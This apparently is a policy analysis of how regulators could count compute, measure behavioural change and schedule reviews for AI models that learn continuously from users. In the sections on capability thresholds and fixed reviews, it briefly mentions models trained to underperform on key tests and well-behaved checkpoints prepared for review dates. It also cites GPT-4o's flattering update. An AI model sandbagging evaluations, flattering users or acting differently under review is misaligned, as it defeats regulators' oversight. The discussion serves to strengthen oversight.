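With the selection logs and serving logs, the auditor can draw a random sample of training examples and trace each one back to the request it came from. The auditor can also draw a random sample from all requests to check what share the developer trained on. If the developer reports 2 per cent, then about 200 requests in a sample of 10,000 should appear in the training batches, give or take 28. If the true share is 3 per cent, the auditor would find about 300.

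An auditor can also check the compute figure against energy records by estimating chip-hours from electricity use. This works only if the developer measured its energy use. The documentation form allows a developer that doesn't know its energy consumption to estimate it from compute, and comparing that estimate with the compute figure would prove nothing. The auditor therefore has to read the field on methods first to see whether the energy figure was measured or estimated.

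A company could falsify all of these records consistently, but several teams would probably have to cooperate, including billing, training and operations. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing a developer's own figures can't rule out fraud, and they suggest protecting employees who report it.

The European Commission has the legal power to do much of this work. It can demand information from developers, which would include the logs. When it evaluates a model, it can also request access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access. For a model that learns from its users, this could also keep the Commission's test sessions out of the training data.

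### Cost, trade secrets and privacy

Storing such a record would be inexpensive for a company with 23,500 chips. At 500 million requests a day and 100 bytes per request, the log would grow by 50 gigabytes a day, or 18 terabytes a year. Much of the information already exists, because customers pay by the token and the training program needs a list of sessions to load. The main expense would be engineering, because developers would have to carry each session's identifier through every stage of the data pipeline, which is much easier to do at the start than to add later.

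Developers wouldn't need to submit the raw logs. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues advise regulators to accept averages instead of a log for every chip. A regulator could likewise accept six totals per month and ask for the details only during an audit. Under the Code, a company that modifies someone else's model needs to document only the modification.

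Trade secrecy is a more serious objection. Anyone who knows a model's size and its serving FLOP can work out how much traffic it gets, and competitors could learn how the developer chooses its data from the ratio of discarded to selected sessions. The hardware-based method reveals less, but it can't separate training compute from inference compute, so a regulator that wants the split has to ask for the more sensitive information.

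The law requires officials who receive the documentation to keep it confidential, and outside experts who evaluate a model for the Commission to have suitable security. But a company facing a fine has a right to see the evidence, so its outside lawyers and technical experts may read unredacted documents in the Commission's file, including some that other companies supplied. They may not pass the contents on to their client, and in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document from them.

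A developer could publish its counting rule without publishing its traffic. For example, it could say that its training total includes update passes and shared serving passes but excludes discarded sessions. This would reveal almost nothing and would let readers compare the total with those of other companies.

The record can also protect users' privacy, because it needs only token counts, dates, checkpoints and an identifier for each session. The developer can replace the identifier with a code that is meaningless outside the company. If the programmer deletes her session, the developer can delete the text and keep the count. An auditor can usually trace a training example back to its request by matching codes and token counts. To check that a code belongs to the text in a training batch, the auditor needs access to the text. The auditor would have to do this check on the developer's premises,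 with a small sample and preferably with sessions from users who have agreed to it.

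## Rules that do not depend on the division

A developer needs to separate training compute from serving compute only if a legal duty depends on the training total. Several researchers want regulators to rely less on that total, mostly for reasons unrelated to learning from users.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) are among the few who raise live learning directly. They ask whether "training compute" should include all the compute used to run a model once models learn continuously after release. They worry that this would put so many models above a threshold that it would no longer distinguish the capable ones. They also wonder whether the definition should reflect how densely updates occur. In the hypothetical service from the earlier calculation, updates take 6 per cent of the compute used each day after release, whereas in pre-training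 they take all of it. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't settle the question, but they expect different US states to answer it differently and some developers to choose whichever count keeps them below the threshold.

Even an exact division of compute between training and inference would not show how much the model had learned. Epoch AI believes OpenAI's o1 is GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning. That training probably took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, yet o1 scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer. Epoch AI thinks using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

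The table applies five kinds of rule to a service that releases a checkpoint every five hours.

| Rule | What would start a review | Does it respond to changed weights? | Does it need the division? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in behaviour | Test results that differ enough from those of the last reviewed version | Yes | No |
| Fixed interval | The date | Yes, at the next review | No |
| Duties on the developer | No particular checkpoint | Only if the duties include testing | Not if the trigger is revenue or total spending |
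| Oversight of inference | Suspicious use or a higher limit on reasoning | Mostly no | No |
| Compute threshold as a first filter | The total passing a set figure, once | Yes, through the compute used | Roughly |

### Measuring how far a model has changed

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) suggest comparing a model's behaviour before and after a modification. Their study belongs to the same Joint Research Centre series as the one by Erben and colleagues. The series informed the Commission's guidelines (European Commission, *New JRC collection of external scientific reports*, 2025) but doesn't represent the Commission's position.

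The proposal covers weight updates during deployment. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention models that learn from user feedback, and would apply the same test whether a model changes in the laboratory or in use. They exclude a chatbot that remembers facts about its user, because only the model's input changes. They also treat better prompting and choosing the best of several answers as changes to the surrounding system, so the proposal doesn't address longer reasoning.

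Their preferred measure gives the model a score in each of four broad domains. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* describes these domains, which include comprehension and quantitative reasoning, and a procedure for testing them. The distance between two versions is the sum of the differences in their scores:

d = Σ |Cₒ,ᵢ − Cₐ,ᵢ|

Here Cₒ,ᵢ is the original model's score in domain i and Cₐ,ᵢ is the altered model's. If all four scores rise by 0.3, the distance is 1.2. An alternative measure takes only the largest difference, here 0.3. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it includes every domain and the distances for successive changes add up to the total distance, provided that each score keeps moving in the same direction.

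Whether small changes can escape review depends on which earlier version the regulator compares each checkpoint with. Suppose a distance of 1 leads to a review, and each checkpoint raises one score by 0.01. The distance from the previous checkpoint is always 0.01, so comparing successive checkpoints never leads to a review. The distance from the last reviewed version reaches 1 after 100 checkpoints, or about three weeks. Adding up the distances between successive checkpoints would not work, because test scores vary slightly even when the model doesn't change, and a random difference of 0.01 each time would add up to 17.5 in a year.

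Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the size of the threshold to policymakers. They also acknowledge that broad scores can miss narrow changes. A model that had learned to help with one kind of weapon might score almost the same as before. For such cases they describe a measure called CAPA, which compares two versions' answers question by question:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

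Observed agreement is high when both versions assign high probability to the same answers. Expected agreement is the level that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. If observed agreement is 0.8 and expected agreement is 0.6, κ is 0.5. A regulator could choose questions about a particular danger, but would first have to compare the old version with itself, because a model that gives two answers a 50 per cent chance each has an observed agreement of only 0.5 with an identical copy.

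A model's tendencies can also change while its abilities stay the same, but Pacchiardi and colleagues leave this for future work. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o too flattering, a problem that a test of comprehension and reasoning would probably not have revealed.

#### How long the tests take

Automated tests can fit into a five-hour cycle. If the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter assistant answers 10,000 questions using 5,000 tokens each, the test takes 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 100 chips would finish in about 17 minutes at the serving speed assumed earlier. Some of the questions would have to stay secret, because users may paste published ones into their sessions and the model could then train on them.

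Expert testing is slower. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes red-teaming and audits as expensive and time-consuming but gives no figures. If an expert evaluation took two weeks, the service would release 67 more checkpoints before it ended. The developer would have to pause updates during the evaluation or accept results for a version no longer in use.

To save time, a regulator could estimate the change in behaviour from something easier to measure, such as the compute used for the modification. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose experiments to test how well this works for each training method. They would vary the amount of training, measure the change in scores and set a compute limit only if the two were closely related. The regulator would then have to count compute the same way the experiments did, even if that method didn't divide it correctly between training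 and inference. Counting only update passes would be enough, so nobody would have to classify the noon pass. But the experiments would have to cover live learning specifically. Pacchiardi and colleagues also warn that adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one. The same amount of compute could therefore produce a small improvement or a serious loss.

#### Changes planned in advance

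The AI Act already has a rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release, such as those used in recruitment. Changes that the provider determined in advance and included in the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so the system needs no new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) similarly says that companies must anticipate which modifications will lead to new obligations.

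Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can limit in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a general-purpose model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon. A developer could instead promise to test every checkpoint and withhold any whose behaviour differed too much from the reviewed version's. This would not require predicting the change, but it would depend on the tests detecting it.

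#### A set level of capability

Duties could also depend on what a model can do now, regardless of how much it has changed. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, wants the US Congress to commission a definition of frontier models based on capabilities relevant to risk. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a revision of his earlier essay, that the EU could adopt capability thresholds under the existing AI Act, but California could not under SB 53. He would test models with a large inference budget, so the rule would cover capabilities gained through longer reasoning as well as through changed weights.

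Test results are easier to dispute than a compute total. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, evaluators have no standard set of tests, and developers might train a model to do badly on the ones that matter. Evaluators can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can hardly prove that it doesn't. They would have to test a live service again after every update.

### Reviews on fixed dates

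If reviews take place on fixed dates, nobody has to measure compute or behaviour to know when one is due. The EU's Code of Practice partly works this way. *Transparency, copyright, security*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, explains that developers run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. They also reassess their safety framework, which sets out how they manage risk, at least every 12 months, and must do so sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies these commitments only to models with systemic risk, so the compute total still affects which developers have to make them.

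Twelve months is a long time between reviews of a live service. In that time, the hypothetical assistant would go through about 1,750 checkpoints and train on 7.3 trillion tokens, almost half as many as in pre-training. With weekly reviews, it would go through 34 checkpoints and train on 140 billion tokens between reviews. In either case, a slow change could continue only until the next review, however small each step was.

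Periodic reviews are more likely to miss a sudden change. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days of its release, so a yearly review would almost certainly have missed it, and a weekly one might have too.

A developer that knows the review date can also prepare a well-behaved checkpoint for it. To prevent this, the reviewer could choose a past version at random, if the developer kept them all. At two bytes per weight, a year's checkpoints of the hypothetical assistant would take up about 350 terabytes, which a company of that size could afford to store.

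The main objection to frequent reviews is the work they require. If an expert evaluation took two weeks, a monthly schedule would keep the evaluators busy for almost half the year, even if the model had hardly changed. A better arrangement would combine brief automated tests of every checkpoint with an expert evaluation once a year, or earlier if the model had changed too much since its last review. The Code's mix of trigger points and yearly assessments would allow this, but it doesn't define how much change should trigger an early evaluation.

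### Duties attached to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies that develop the most advanced models, as US law does with banks and insurers. The law could apply, for example, to any company whose annual spending on AI research or compute exceeded a set amount. They point out that California's vetoed SB 1047, which had a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, would almost certainly not have covered OpenAI's o1-mini, although the model outperformed many larger ones at programming. A law aimed at the company would have applied regardless of how OpenAI trained the model.

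Such a law covers both the noon pass and the five o'clock update as part of the company's business, and it applies whether or not there is a new checkpoint. It can also impose duties that aren't tied to any one model, such as protecting secret algorithms or preventing an employee from sabotaging safety systems.

A financial trigger can still depend on the division if it is based on research spending. If the hypothetical service classified the cost of serving candidate sessions as research, its annual research spending would rise by about $81 million without any change in what it did. A trigger based on revenue or total compute spending avoids this problem. Total compute spending grows with a service's popularity, but that matters less when the aim is to find large developers.

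A spending trigger could miss a small company that downloads a powerful model and trains it further. The law would still need rules about when to test a large company's models. SB 53, for example, lets large developers decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

ARI, a US advocacy group, argues that developers can't be left to set their own standards. It says that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no law requires their safety practices to be adequate.

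Closer supervision might help. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* cites a proposal to let supervisors "prohibit, delay, order modifications to, or undo" a model's deployment. In a live service, undoing a deployment could mean restoring an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Supervisors who saw the test results for every checkpoint wouldn't need to wait for a threshold or a date before acting. Another option, described in Lawfare, is an industry body that would set binding rules for all frontier developers under a government agency's oversight. Critics fear that the companies would control such a body or that its rules would stifle them. But its members would understand how live training works, which the staff of a new government office might not.

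### Overseeing inference

Some proposals focus on how companies run models after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. These include counting the tokens in each request, identifying customers, filtering outputs and shutting down a deployment. Ansari cautions that technology that works in a commercial product may not be reliable enough for regulation. None of the twenty would be adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

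Ansari is concerned with longer reasoning, software that turns models into agents, and small models that run on consumer hardware. None of these involves learning from users, and the mechanisms mostly don't detect changed weights. An output filter would treat the noon request the same way whether or not the model had changed since morning. The advantage is that a separate filter keeps working after an update. Safeguards that the developer trained into the model are less secure. Ansari notes that fine-tuning can remove them, and live updates might weaken them by accident.

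Secure hardware can certify which version of a model produced a given output, so an inspector could check that customers were getting the checkpoint named in the developer's records. The developer would have to register a new reference code every five hours. Ansari expects this mechanism to need two or three more years, mainly because providers haven't built it into their products.

*The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi) proposes that developers declare the maximum reasoning budget for each request, test dangerous capabilities at that maximum, and log the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. The reason is that a test with a small budget becomes outdated when the developer later allows a larger one. DeepSeek-R1, for example, matched o1's reported performance with only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. These proposals assume that the weights stay the same, so the five-hour service would need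 a new evaluation if its budget increased, but not if it went through 1,750 checkpoints with the same budget.

Ord suggests keeping a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. This proposal also doesn't address live learning. A model above the lower threshold at release would already be subject to the rules, but its later updates wouldn't lead to another review.

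Like Caputo, Ansari acknowledges that monitoring requests intrudes on privacy. Monitoring also misses open models run on people's own computers, which may learn from their users without any provider seeing the updates.

### Keeping compute as a first filter

Most of these alternatives require a finished model, a company already large enough to regulate, or access to customers' requests. But a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, in time to take precautions such as better security. The estimate costs almost nothing compared with an expert evaluation, and it spares small developers from having to prove their models are harmless.

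*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends thresholds as a filter that leads to further scrutiny. Some critics accept that role too. Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in models that use the most compute, and Ord doesn't think longer reasoning is a reason to abandon thresholds. Ansari considers them useful for screening models but insufficient on their own.

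A filter doesn't have to be exact, especially if regulators can correct its mistakes. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. Developers can also contest a classification. For the hypothetical service, the 20-day difference between counting and ignoring shared serving passes is therefore not very important, though the much larger difference from counting discarded sessions would still matter.

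A lower threshold would make the division matter even less. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests a safety margin to allow for improvements after pre-training. With a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the hypothetical model would have been covered on release day under every counting rule. But many more models would be covered too. That would be reasonable only if crossing the threshold led to a brief check rather than the full set of duties.

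The filter has two weaknesses for live learning. Compute used after release depends on future traffic, so it is harder to estimate in advance. And a model crosses a threshold only once, so later updates can't trigger another review. A regulator could require a review each time the total doubled, but the division would then matter again, because the first doubling for the hypothetical service would take 750 days if only update passes counted, 563 with shared serving passes and 173 with all candidates. Once a model has crossed the threshold, test results and fixed dates are therefore better grounds for a new review than counting more compute.
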